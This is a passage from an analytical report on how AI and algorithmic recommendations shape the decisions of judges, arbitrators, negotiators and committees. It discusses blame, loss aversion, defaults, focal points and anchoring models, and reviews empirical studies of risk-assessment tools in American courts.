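Loss aversion makes Δ_I equal to (k − 1) × c_I and Δ_II equal to (k − 1) × c_II, so the more serious mistake always adds the larger extra loss. In the worked example, a k of 1.5 would give a Δ_I of 0.5. Loss aversion alone therefore can't make both extra losses equal to 1, though blame could make up the difference.

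An experimenter could separate fear of blame from loss aversion by guaranteeing that only the judge would ever see the recommendation. This should remove the fear of blame but leave the loss aversion. McLaughlin and Spiess didn't run such a test, as their paper is theoretical. It is also an open question whether a recommendation sets the reference point. An experienced judge may instead compare outcomes with the courthouse's usual practice and barely notice the recommendation.

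### Defaults read as advice

Blame and loss aversion can change a decision without changing what the judge believes. A default may also influence people because they infer something from it about whoever chose it, as Madrian and Shea suspected when employees kept the 3 percent contribution rate. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, tested this idea in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving.

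In their studies, people who were more willing to donate their own organs were also more likely to think that others should donate and that enrolment should be the default. A default is therefore some evidence of what the person who set it favours. Other participants inferred from the default on organ donation or retirement saving whether policymakers would enrol themselves and whether those policymakers thought others should.

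*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication with 602 Americans, reproduced three of the experiments and added a condition with no default. Participants drew conclusions about the policymakers' attitudes even when there was no default. They saw having no default as closer to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. This suggests that people may treat an opt-out scheme as advice to enroll but an opt-in scheme as closer to no advice. McKenzie and colleagues attribute only part of the default effect to this kind of inference, so inertia could still explain much of it.

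Even when an AI system states its recommendation openly, people may infer something from the institution's decision to install it. In the cancer experiment, participants learned that the system had the necessary regulatory approvals and that the hospital had adopted it for routine use. They may have blamed the doctor for disregarding the hospital's judgment as much as the AI's. A judge may similarly infer that if the court puts "release not recommended" at the top of the file, somebody will probably ask questions about a release that goes wrong.

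### Prudence and normative force

A judge who jails at 30 percent to stay out of trouble still thinks release is the right decision. Their conduct isn't evidence that the recommendation has become their standard of fairness, just as slowing down for a speed camera isn't evidence of respect for the speed limit.

But the people the judge fears may sincerely believe that a recommendation should carry weight. The mock jurors rated doctors as less reasonable for rejecting the AI's advice, so they seem to have thought a careful doctor would take it into account. An audience can therefore treat a recommendation as a standard while decision-makers follow it only to protect themselves. Decision-makers could even keep following it if nobody in the audience believed in the standard, as long as each expected others to blame them for departing from it.

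Disagreeing with a recommendation can be difficult because people demand a justification or for other reasons. One way to tell which is to ask whether a good reason would remove the difficulty. A good reason satisfies a demand for justification, but if the software makes a judge click through five extra screens to override it, the clicking takes just as long however good the reason is. Penn State reports that mock jurors' perception of liability softened when they learned the AI's error rates. This would be expected if jurors want a reason for the disagreement and the AI's fallibility provides one, although the error rates might also have made them more lenient in general.

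New Jersey law requires a court that departs from a risk assessment's recommendation when setting the terms of a release to explain why in the release document (Justia, *2021 New Jersey Revised Statutes*, 2021). According to a summary of a 2018 ruling from New Jersey Courts, the recommendations do not replace judicial discretion, but a court must still explain a departure. In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), an appeals court refused to treat a recommendation to detain as a presumption that the defendant has to overcome. Under a rule that the state has since narrowed, it held that a judge could rely on such a recommendation as initial evidence for detention but did not have to. The court sent the case back for reconsideration, partly because the trial judge had not explained a departure from the recommendation.

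A rule that judges must explain departures in writing gives recommendations normative force whether or not any judge thinks they are fair. Writing the explanation also takes time, even when the decision turns out well. McLaughlin and Spiess model this in a version where any departure has a fixed cost d. After a recommendation to jail, the threshold for jailing becomes (c_I − d) / (c_I + c_II), or zero if that is negative. In the worked example, a d of 0.25 lowers the threshold to one quarter. If d is above 1, the judge will jail a defendant they know to be harmless, because a needless detention costs them less than the departure. The main model never predicts this, because a judge who is certain has no fear of being wrong.

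The fixed cost seems a better fit for disputes about fairness, where no later event can prove the arbitrator wrong. The arbitrator's remaining concerns are the awkwardness of explaining 24,000 to a homeowner who has seen the AI's 18,000, and the risk that the homeowner will cite the AI's figure in a complaint.

Loss aversion and implied advice are less plausible sources of normative force. A judge may fear a loss measured from the recommendation without thinking that departing from it requires a reason. Someone who reads a default as advice learns what another person favours. This is evidence, but it gives them a reason to comply only to the extent that they trust that person's knowledge or accept their authority. Either might become a standard over time, but these experiments did not test for that.

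### When the institution wants deference

A court may want its judges to defer. It may have adopted the program because judges treat similar defendants differently, or because some weigh the two mistakes in a way the law doesn't allow. Discouraging disagreement would then be part of the design. McLaughlin and Spiess accept that extra losses can improve decisions if the judge and the institution disagree about c_I and c_II.

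Pressure to agree with a recommendation corrects a judge's values only if it moves the judge's threshold toward the law's. Suppose the law treats a bad release as twice as serious as a needless detention, but a judge treats them as equally serious. The law's threshold is one third and the judge's is one half. With a Δ_II of 1, a recommendation to jail lowers the judge's threshold to 1 / (1 + 1 + 1), which matches the law's. But if Δ_I is also 1, a recommendation to release raises the judge's threshold to two thirds, which is further from the law's than it was before.

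In the model, deference wastes information when the judge and the court agree about how bad each mistake is. The judge has information the program lacks, from hearing the defendant answer questions. If the judge agrees with the program to stay out of trouble, that information doesn't affect the decision. The artificial case with two numbers shows how much this can matter. The figures below count only the two mistakes and leave out the judge's fear of blame. The program recommends jail when its number is above 0.5, which is the best cutoff for a judge with no extra losses.

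| How the judge decides | Average cost per defendant |
|---|---|
| Alone, with no recommendation | 0.333 |
| With a recommendation, both Δ = 0 | 0.167 |
| With a recommendation, both Δ = 1 | 0.180 |
| With a recommendation, both Δ = 10 | 0.290 |
| Always copies the recommendation | 0.375 |

When the judge uses the recommendation purely as information, it halves the overall loss, and extra losses of 1 undo very little of that gain. Copying the recommendation is worse than having none, but in this example the judge would do better without the program only if the extra losses exceeded about 25, more than twelve times the loss from a bad release. If the program had weaker information, smaller extra losses would make it harmful. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every possible way of giving recommendations does worse than giving none, and they suggest withholding some recommendations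 as a remedy.

These results assume that the judge interprets both numbers perfectly. Real judges may mistake a defendant's nervousness for guilt, or their "private information" may be partly prejudice, and suppressing prejudice does a court no harm. People also tend to give good advice too little weight, according to research on advice-taking. A modest penalty for disagreeing might push them closer to the right weight, but there is no guarantee that it would be the right size or fall on the people who most need it.

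Deference can also hide the program's mistakes from the institution. If judges override the program only when they have noticed something it missed, their overrides show where it goes wrong. Once judges start deferring to the program to protect themselves, the records will show high agreement, which administrators could easily mistake for evidence that the program is accurate.

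## The case that some starting proposal is unavoidable and a good one helps

If the dispute service switched off its AI system, the builder and the homeowner would still start from the builder's bill for 30,000 dollars. The homeowner's figure of 10,000 was a reply to it. In a criminal court the first figure may be the prosecutor's demand, and in a committee it may be last year's budget or the chair's draft. On this view, people rarely judge from scratch, so an AI proposal mostly replaces another starting point. That other starting point often comes from somebody with a stake in the result, so a careful, neutral proposal could leave everyone better off. Legislatures rely on a similar assumption when they adopt sentencing guidelines.

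The premise has some theoretical support. Tu and Goel cite two models of deliberation in which the outcome can disproportionately resemble the first speakers' preferences, even though every participant is rational. If that is right, people who see an AI's figure should be compared with people who start from the bill, the demand or the status quo. Showing that they end up closer to the AI's figure than people who see no figure isn't enough.

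That comparison won't always favour the AI. The homeowner knows that the builder wrote the bill and can allow for bias in it, and the homeowner's own low offer helps counteract it. People may not make the same allowance for a figure that looks neutral, so a slanted one could do more harm than an openly partisan demand.

### Focal points

A neutral proposal can end a stalemate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose two strangers have to meet in New York tomorrow and can't communicate beforehand. According to the American Economic Association, many of the economist Thomas Schelling's students gave the same answer: wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. That answer is a focal point, an outcome people converge on because each expects the others to, even though it is no better in itself than three o'clock at the library.

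*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) extends the idea to people whose interests conflict. In one of Schelling's informal questionnaires, one person has lost 16 dollars and another has found it. The owner offers a reward of 2 dollars and the finder demands half. Each must write down a claim without further discussion, and if the claims add up to more than 16 dollars, both get nothing. A respected mediator then visits each of them, suggests 11 dollars for the owner and 5 for the finder, and leaves without waiting for a reply. All eight people who played the owner and all seven who played the finder wrote down the mediator's figures. An owner who expects the finder to claim 5 can do no better than claim 11, whatever the owner thinks of the split.

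A proposal can have this effect without being neutral. In another problem, two players win prizes only if they choose the same letter out of five. One player proposes R, the letter best for that player, just before the organiser forbids further communication. Five of the eight players who had made the proposal chose R, as did eight of the nine who had received it. When players have no other basis for choosing, the opening offer can win by default, much as the view's defenders fear.

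Background facts can also steer people toward a particular settlement, as a proposal does. Schelling asked two people with incomes of 100 and 150 dollars to divide a tax of 25 dollars, again without talking. Twelve of the 16 respondents divided it 10 to 15, in proportion to income. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most people split the tax equally. An AI system that summarises a dispute might therefore influence the settlement through the facts it includes, without naming a sum. The samples were small, though, and Schelling reports no group that faced the lost-money problem without the mediator.

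Schelling argues that focal points matter even though the builder and the homeowner can talk to each other and don't have to guess. Suppose that, to avoid a trial, the builder would accept anything above 14,000 and the homeowner would pay anything up to 22,000. Whichever sum in that range they consider, one of them can hope that the other will give way a little more. A builder who retreats from 30,000 to 19,350 invites a demand for 19,000, because there is no obvious reason to stop at one and not the other. A builder who retreats to the AI's 18,000 can stop there and ask, as Schelling puts it, "If not here, where?" Schelling thinks that parties often accept a mediator's proposal out of resignation rather than because they find it fair.

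In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) explains this with the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. If the homeowner is sure that the builder will hold out for exactly 18,000, the best response is to pay 18,000. The same is true of 15,000 or 21,000, so the bargaining has many equilibria, and self-interest alone doesn't determine which one they reach. Anything that draws both sides' attention to one equilibrium can lead them to expect it and so to choose it. A shared idea of justice can do this even among people who care only about money.

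Focal points are therefore another source of normative force. Once both sides expect to settle at 18,000, a builder who asks for 20,000 has to explain why the homeowner shouldn't ask for 16,000 in return. This is true even if neither of them trusts the AI's accuracy or fears blame from an audience. But a bad figure can create the same need to justify departing from it, provided both sides prefer it to court. A proposal of 15,000 might have ended the stalemate just as quickly and cost the builder 3,000 dollars. Myerson describes coordinating people's expectations as a basic function of political leadership, and whoever configures the dispute service gains a little of that power.

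### Experiments with neutral suggestions

If neutral suggestions end stalemates, adding one should produce more agreements. A French laboratory experiment tested this for conciliation, in which a third party suggests settlements that nobody has to accept. Participants first earned 15 euros each by converting numbers into letters. Two "litigants" then had 60 seconds to agree on how to share a loss of 10 euros. If they failed, a computer imposed a preselected split, called the judgment, and took another euro from each of them. Each litigant had a 50% chance of learning the judgment beforehand.

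Some pairs bargained alone, while others had a conciliator, a third participant who always knew the judgment and could suggest splits to both litigants. The conciliator earned the same whatever the litigants decided. Litigants couldn't accept a suggestion directly, so one of them had to propose it to the other.

Litigants reached agreement in about 71 percent of 1,670 rounds, and conciliators made almost no difference to that rate. When every possible judgment was equally likely, failures to agree were 0.2 percentage points more common with a conciliator, with a margin of error of about ±7 points. When the judgments were extreme, they were 2 points more common, also well within the margin of error. Conciliators didn't significantly change the average agreed split either, but they did help litigants reach agreement faster and with fewer offers.

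The results differed between pairs. Conciliation made agreements more equal when both litigants had divided money selfishly in a separate task. In *Production et performance de l'activité de conciliation civile en France*, a report on the team's wider research, Belarouci, Bobin and colleagues (2022) add that people who tolerated more risk settled less often unless a conciliator was present. Subgroup results are more likely to be flukes than the main comparison, so these findings need repeating.

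Real conciliators also have more authority than a fellow participant in a laboratory. In interviews with Belarouci and colleagues, French conciliators said they made little use of the law, yet they referred to it to set limits on the bargaining and establish their own legitimacy. From 2003 to 2019 they resolved about 58 percent of the disputes people brought to them directly and 61 percent of those judges referred. These rates don't show what conciliation added, because some disputes would have settled anyway.

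Suggestions had more influence in an American experiment, even though they were random. In *Nonbinding Recommendations*, Dickinson and Hunnicutt had 77 pairs bargain for 20 rounds over a number, with one side earning more if it was high and the other if it was low. In some conditions, a suggested number appeared halfway through each three-minute round. A computer drew it from a bell curve centred on the equal split, and participants had seen the curve. Pairs settled on higher numbers when the suggested number was higher.

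The suggestion contained no information about what either side deserved, so learning about the merits can't explain this. Participants may have treated the number as a focal point, or each may have anchored on it. The evidence that suggestions prevented disputes is weaker. In two of the conditions, a computerised arbitrator decided any unsettled round without using the suggestion. Pairs who had seen a suggestion still went to arbitration less often than pairs who had not (p = 0.06). In rounds where both sides got nothing if they failed to agree, suggestions made no statistically clear difference.

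Dickinson and Hunnicutt also explain how a suggestion could backfire. People who dislike risk may settle because they don't know what an arbitrator would decide, and a suggestion that reveals the likely decision reduces that uncertainty. The French conciliators may have done this by accident, since they knew the judgment and their first suggestions tended to lie about halfway between it and an equal split. In the kitchen dispute, the 18,000 might bring the parties together if they read it as a suggested meeting point, but it might make both of them less afraid of court if they read it as a prediction of the court's award.

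Trust in the source may matter too. In *When Does Mediation Work?*, Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux gave bargainers either a mediator's recommendation, a mediator's opinion of what was fair, or a recommendation that combined several mediators' views. None of these systematically produced more agreements, faster bargaining or fairer outcomes. Preliminary results suggest that mediation worked only for people who trusted the mediator, although trusting people may also be easier to bargain with. If trust is the cause, naming a figure isn't enough to make it focal. Each side may also need to believe that the other will take the source seriously.

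These experiments give limited support to IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*, which advises policymakers to put a non-binding stage before any binding one. A mediator might achieve more by learning what the parties won't tell each other. In a theoretical model, Horner, Morelli and Squintani show that mediators who can't enforce their recommendations can be as effective as arbitrators, as long as the parties first confide in them. The recommendation must not reveal to a strong party that its opponent is weak. The French conciliators couldn't filter information this way. An AI service that took private submissions could, but neither party could then check how it had used the other's submission.

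### A draft that passes from pair to pair

Committees and citizens' panels revise a text many times, so later revisions might correct a poor first draft. That matters when an AI system writes the first draft, as the Habermas Machine does when it composes group statements from members' written opinions. *Sequential Deliberation for Social Choice* (Fain and colleagues, 2017) models repeated revision mathematically. In the model, two people picked at random are shown the current outcome, which stands unless they agree to change it. Their result then goes to another random pair.

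Suppose the outcome is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a grant that goes to parks rather than roads. The current share is 0.3, and the two people ideally want 0.5 and 0.9. Both want more for parks, so they agree to raise the share to 0.5, but no further, because the first person would then lose. If one had wanted more than 0.3 and the other less, any change would have hurt one of them, so the share would have stayed at 0.3. In both cases, the result is the median, or middle value, of the two ideals and the current share.

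Distortion measures the quality of the outcome. It is the average distance between people's ideals and the outcome, divided by the smallest average distance that any outcome could achieve, so 1 is perfect. In the long run, the expected distortion is at most about 1.21. Ten rounds are enough to guarantee an expected distortion within 0.01 of that limit, however many people there are and wherever the process starts. In this version, the quality of the first draft therefore has little lasting effect.

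Fain and colleagues treat the current outcome only as the fallback if bargaining fails. Tu and Goel add the pull of the existing draft, λ, which softens what each person asks for before the bargaining starts. If U and V are the two ideals and O_{t−1} is the current outcome, the next outcome is:

O_t = (1 − λ) × Median(U, V, O_{t−1}) + λ × O_{t−1}

In the parks example with λ = 0.4, the median is 0.5, so the new share is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42. Without the draft's influence, it would have been 0.5.

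Tu and Goel study how long the first draft matters by comparing two runs of the process that start from different drafts but then draw the same pairs. At any point in the gap between the two current outcomes, bargaining leaves the gap open if a pair's ideals lie on opposite sides of that point and closes it if they lie on the same side. The chance of opposite sides is 2G(1 − G), where G is the share of people whose ideals lie below the point, which is at most one half. Bargaining alone would therefore close at least half the gap on average, but the pull of the drafts preserves a share λ of the old gap. After each round, the expected gap is at least λ times its previous size and at most λ + (1 − λ)/2 = (1 + λ)/2 times.

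The table starts one run at 0 and the other at 1, the widest possible gap.

| λ | Largest expected gap after ten rounds | Smallest expected gap after ten rounds | Rounds that guarantee an expected gap below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 59 |

Now suppose an AI system writes a first draft of 0.8 where a neutral drafter would have written 0.5. After ten rounds with λ = 0.4, the AI's draft raises the expected outcome by less than 0.01. With λ = 0.9, the increase is between 0.10 and 0.18.

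Strong anchoring has an advantage in the long run, however. Once the starting point no longer affects the outcome, a larger λ never increases the expected average distance from people's ideals. Each pair moves the outcome only part of the way, so one unusual pair can't move it far. If people's ideals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the long-run distortion is 1.14 with no anchoring, between 1.05 and 1.07 with λ = 0.4, and about 1.01 with λ = 0.9.

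That improvement depends on the population. Suppose about 71 percent of people want 0 and the rest want 1. The outcome that minimises the average distance is 0, but a strongly anchored process settles near 0.15, where the expected moves up and down cancel out. The distortion is then about 1.21 for every λ. A strongly anchored committee may also finish long before the process settles. If it meets ten times with λ = 0.9, the result will still depend heavily on its first draft, so a good first draft is especially valuable.

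Tu and Goel don't estimate λ from real deliberations, and they leave the use of AI tools to future work. Bailey and colleagues found an average weight on advice of 0.39, which is close to a λ of 0.4, but their figure measures how much people change their own estimates, not how much they change what they ask for.

### The same proposal before every pair

People's revisions gradually replace an AI system's first draft. They don't replace a recommendation that the system displays afresh at every meeting. The extension that follows is this report's own, not Tu and Goel's. It keeps their model but makes everyone shift toward a fixed AI proposal, A, instead of toward the current draft:

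O_t = Median((1 − λ)U + λA, (1 − λ)V + λA, O_{t−1})

We can write each outcome as O_t = (1 − λ)X_t + λA. Multiplying three numbers by the same positive factor and adding the same amount to each doesn't change which is in the middle, so X_t = Median(U, V, X_{t−1}), which is the original process with no anchoring. In the long run, the outcomes have the same distribution as (1 − λ) times the unanchored outcome plus λA.

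If the unanchored outcomes centre on 0.5, the AI always proposes 0.8 and λ is 0.4, the new centre is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.62. With λ = 0.9, it is 0.77. The first draft's influence fades as quickly as it would with no anchoring, but the pull toward A persists because every new pair sees the proposal. Nobody's ideal has changed, so a private survey would find the same views as before even though the group's decisions had moved from 0.5 to 0.62.

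A repeated proposal can still help. It makes the outcome vary less from round to round, and that can outweigh the harm from its lean. If ideals are spread evenly, distortion equals 1 plus four times the average squared distance of the outcome from 0.5, which gives these long-run figures:

| What the AI proposes every time | Distortion with λ = 0.4 | Distortion with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
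| 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.29 |

With no AI proposal and no other anchoring, distortion would be 1.14. A proposal of 0.5 lowers it whether the pull is moderate or strong. Even a proposal of 0.8 lowers it when the pull is moderate, but clearly raises it when the pull is strong.

Such averages ignore the direction of the errors. If a hundred committees worked without the AI, some would give too much to parks and others too little. If they all used the same system, they would all lean toward 0.8, and people who wanted more money for roads would tend to lose out everywhere.

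The extension also weakens the argument from unavoidability, which is about starting proposals. With λ = 0.4 again, a partisan chair who opens with an extreme draft of 1 raises the expected outcome ten rounds later by less than 0.02 compared with a draft of 0.5. An AI system that proposes a moderate-looking 0.6 at every meeting raises the long-run centre by 0.04 for as long as people keep consulting it. A chair who proposed 0.6 at every meeting would have the same effect, but only on their own committees.

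The result assumes that people respond as strongly to the tenth showing of a figure as to the first. They might start to ignore it or learn to correct for its bias, and λ would then fall. They might also come to agree with it, and then their ideals would shift and the private survey would no longer centre on 0.5.

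## The case that people discount or override AI proposals

These concerns matter only if λ is well above zero, and sceptics think it often isn't. In their version of the kitchen dispute, the homeowner objects that no computer has seen the sink, and the arbitrator glances at the 18,000 and awards the 24,000 they already had in mind. The sceptics' best evidence comes from American courts, where judges have worked with algorithmic recommendations since the early 2000s and regularly reject them. A proposal that people can reject that often without consequences hardly looks like a standard of fairness.

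### Small effects in court

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on tools that estimate whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend. They conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and they find no sign that judges rely on them too heavily. They cite a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. But that figure covers all cases, including those where the advice agreed with the participant's prediction and so gave no reason to change it. If the participants and the algorithm disagreed in a third of cases, participants would have changed their predictions in about a fifth of the disagreements.

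The review also reports a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues, in which the tools reduced the odds of incarceration by 37 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this a small reduction, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50 percent to 39 percent, which is not obviously small. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, however, so the figure is weak evidence for either side.

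Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses interim data from the trial. At a first hearing there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature. The researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a set of risk scores based on age and criminal history, along with an overall recommendation. Seeing the assessment did not reduce the judge's mistakes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this null result, from 1,891 cases, to mean that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice.

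The null result is about mistakes, and the recommendation still had a modest influence on the judge's decisions. When the judge saw it, agreement with it rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±4. Since the judge disagreed with the tool in just over 30 percent of cases, showing the recommendation removed about a sixth of the disagreement.

The trial also shows why an override rate is a poor measure of influence. Suppose the judges in one court would agree with a tool in 68 of 100 cases without seeing it and in 70 after seeing it, while in another court the numbers are 45 and 70. Both courts have an override rate of 30 percent, but the tool changed far more decisions in the second.

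Dyevre and Shahvaroughi admit that the good studies cover only a few tools in a few places, nearly all of them American. They did not search exhaustively, so their selection may be skewed toward studies they already knew. Most of the tools just add up points for things like age and earlier arrests, and the reviewers could identify only one court or parole system using modern machine learning, for parole decisions in Pennsylvania. A judge who disregards a score of 4 out of 6 might respond differently to a draft judgment with reasons.

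### Effects that cancel out

A tool's average effect can be near zero even when it has substantial effects in opposite directions. If one offender's sentence falls from 12 months to 9 and another's rises from 12 to 15, the average stays at 12, although the tool has changed each sentence by a quarter.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing nonviolent offenders, which the state hoped would divert low-risk people from jail and prison. Overall incarceration and average sentence length did not change, and the estimates were precise. But sentences rose for offenders with high scores and fell for those with low ones. Stevenson and Doleac also compared people with almost the same score on either side of the cutoff for recommending diversion. Those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less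 likely to go to jail or prison than those who were not, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

Part of this result still supports the sceptics. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the scores less as the years went by. They also resisted the tool on a question of fairness. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but Virginia's judges had long been lenient with young offenders, whom they considered less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that full compliance would have raised the incarceration rate of young defendants by 15 percentage points relative to older ones, but the actual increase was 4 points. So the judges mostly kept to their own view of what young offenders deserve, though their decisions moved about a quarter of the way toward the tool's recommendations.

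### How often bail judges override, and how well

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of a new arrest from 1 to 6 and recommended detention only for those who scored 6. Defendants went free in 54 percent of the cases where the algorithm recommended detention and stayed in jail in 12 percent of those where it recommended release. Overall, judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases.

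The 54 percent is hard to reconcile with the view that a recommendation makes disagreement costly. If judges mainly feared blame for a bad release, they would hardly ever reject a recommendation to detain. Some of these overrides may reflect less disagreement than they appear to, because the researchers counted defendants who paid cash bail as released, and a judge might set bail without expecting the defendant to pay it.

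The judges often rejected the recommendations, but they also responded to them. The release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, even though defendants just above and just below that point should be nearly alike in risk. The score on the judge's report also changed there, from 5 to 6, so the recommendation may not account for the whole drop. Evidently, though, judges can release most of the people an algorithm recommends detaining and still detain some whom they would have released on a slightly lower score.

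It is harder to establish whether the overrides were good decisions, since a judge may override the algorithm because they tolerate more risk than its designers did. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 defendants out of 100, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. The judge had jailed some of those 80, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used those judges' cases to estimate how the defendants jailed by other judges would have behaved.

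At the same release rate, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more missed court dates and new arrests than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than random overrides would have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details such as an out-of-state address, and they jailed more low-risk people after hearing the case of someone else arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

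Bail judges in this city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, so they could not easily defend these overrides as reflecting a different view of justice. In Dane County, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool in every case would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, including more needless cash bail. A high override rate may reassure people who worry about deference to machines, but whether it benefits defendants depends on whether the judge or the tool predicts better.

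### Aversion and appreciation

Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation when they prefer advice for that reason. People underweight human advice too, so a study can't show aversion just by finding that they give an AI system's advice little weight. An experimenter has to compare how people weigh the same advice when it is labeled as coming from an AI system and when it is labeled as coming from a person.

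People can also leave a tool unused without being averse to it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Pennsylvania judges ignored a sentencing tool for reasons other than distrust: counties had their own norms about pre-sentence reports, the state's sentencing commission had altered the tool after years of resistance, and judges were poorly informed about it. The same judges might have behaved quite differently if the launch had been better run.

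Experiments about courts have given conflicting results. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) cites research in which 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions as more useful than decisions by human experts in important judicial matters. But people in an experiment by Yalcin and colleagues trusted a human judge more than an algorithm to handle a divorce.

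Watamura and colleagues then ran two experiments, each with about 1,700 Japanese participants acting as jurors in a murder case. Half read that the judge favoured prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and the other half read the reverse. All of them then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). If they deferred more to the judge, their answers should have been higher when the judge favoured prison. Neither experiment found such a difference, even when there were mitigating circumstances, such as a wife having killed a violent husband, where the researchers had expected jurors to prefer a human's judgment.

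That result counts against a general aversion to AI in court, but it is little help in judging how much influence the AI had, because no group decided without advice. If the judge and the AI each moved people two points in opposite directions, the average would be the same as if everyone had ignored both.

People treat AI worse in bargaining. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a game in which three players divide 12 points and any two can make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less. Players with the human label who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering an average of 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Players who had the AI label without knowing it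 also offered less to "AI" opponents.

The gap was about as large when the instructions described the AI as acting on behalf of a person, so the fact that a machine has no use for money doesn't seem to explain it. The finding would matter a great deal if the builder sent an AI agent to haggle over the kitchen. It is less relevant to the dispute service's figure of 18,000, because the service isn't asking for a share. People may be stingy toward an AI opponent and still accept a figure from an AI that seems neutral.

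Some people would rather not take part in a process that involves AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 Germans in February 2025. Each read about six tasks in running a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts, with three randomly assigned to AI and three to humans. People were less willing to join when AI did the task, and they expected the deliberation to be of lower quality. These negative effects were larger among those who saw AI as risky and smaller among those who saw it as beneficial.

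These were reactions to short descriptions, and what people say about AI can be a poor guide to what they do. In the donation experiment, people's higher opinion of the chatbots did not show in what they gave. People who say they distrust AI could just as easily move toward its draft once they see it. The German result could even mean that an AI system has more influence, because if wary people stay home, those who turn up will be the most open to its proposals. The survey didn't test this, but it could bias studies that measure influence only among volunteers.

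### Citing the score when it suits

Judges may also use risk scores to justify decisions they have already made. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and spent 50 hours observing hearings in one of them. The judges relied on scores selectively. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because it reflected a long criminal history. Garcia also detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine. Esthappan concludes that the scores expand judges' discretion, since judges can cite the scores that support their decisions and disregard the rest.

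Even if the score changes only what the judge says, citing it works only if the audience accepts it as a good reason. Judge Hall admitted to using scores to justify decisions that a victim opposed, such as releasing someone the victim wanted in jail. This would hardly work if victims and voters thought the score was worthless, so it has some normative force for them, whatever Hall privately thinks of it.

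That cover may also change decisions, because a judge who favours release might not dare to order it without a score to point to. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that this happened with sex offenders in Virginia. The state designed its tool to authorise only longer sentences, and only for high-risk offenders, yet sentences fell on average. A low score may have protected judges from blame if the offender reoffended, though Stevenson and Doleac did not test this explanation. Albright reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations in Kentucky increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases.

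The judges' language also suggests that departures need a reason. Most of the hearings Esthappan observed opened with an announcement like "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When judges went against a score, they habitually said "despite the [risk score]" and added a brief moral remark about the case. They took the score as the starting point and explained their departure from it, but only perfunctorily. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the fixed cost of departing, d, would be close to zero, which would explain how judges can keep speaking respectfully of the scores while overriding them so often.

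Esthappan's evidence consists mostly of what judges said about themselves, so it can't show how many decisions the scores changed. But some judges described relying on scores whose accuracy they doubted. Judge Williams thought the underlying information was unreliable but still found very high and very low scores useful. Judge Brown said he wanted to know why a score was high before deciding whether to agree with it. But hearings in these courts typically last about five minutes, and he also described rushing into court unprepared, opening the file and going straight to the score.

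## What AI recommendations do to judges and arbitrators

A judge who relies on a score may simply be learning from it. To test whether a recommendation influences professionals beyond the information it contains, researchers need either a number that contains no information or a recommendation that only repeats what the judge already knows. Psychologists have used random numbers in experiments. Outside the laboratory, mistakes in Maryland's sentencing forms and a change in Kentucky's bail law came close to providing such tests.

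### Random numbers

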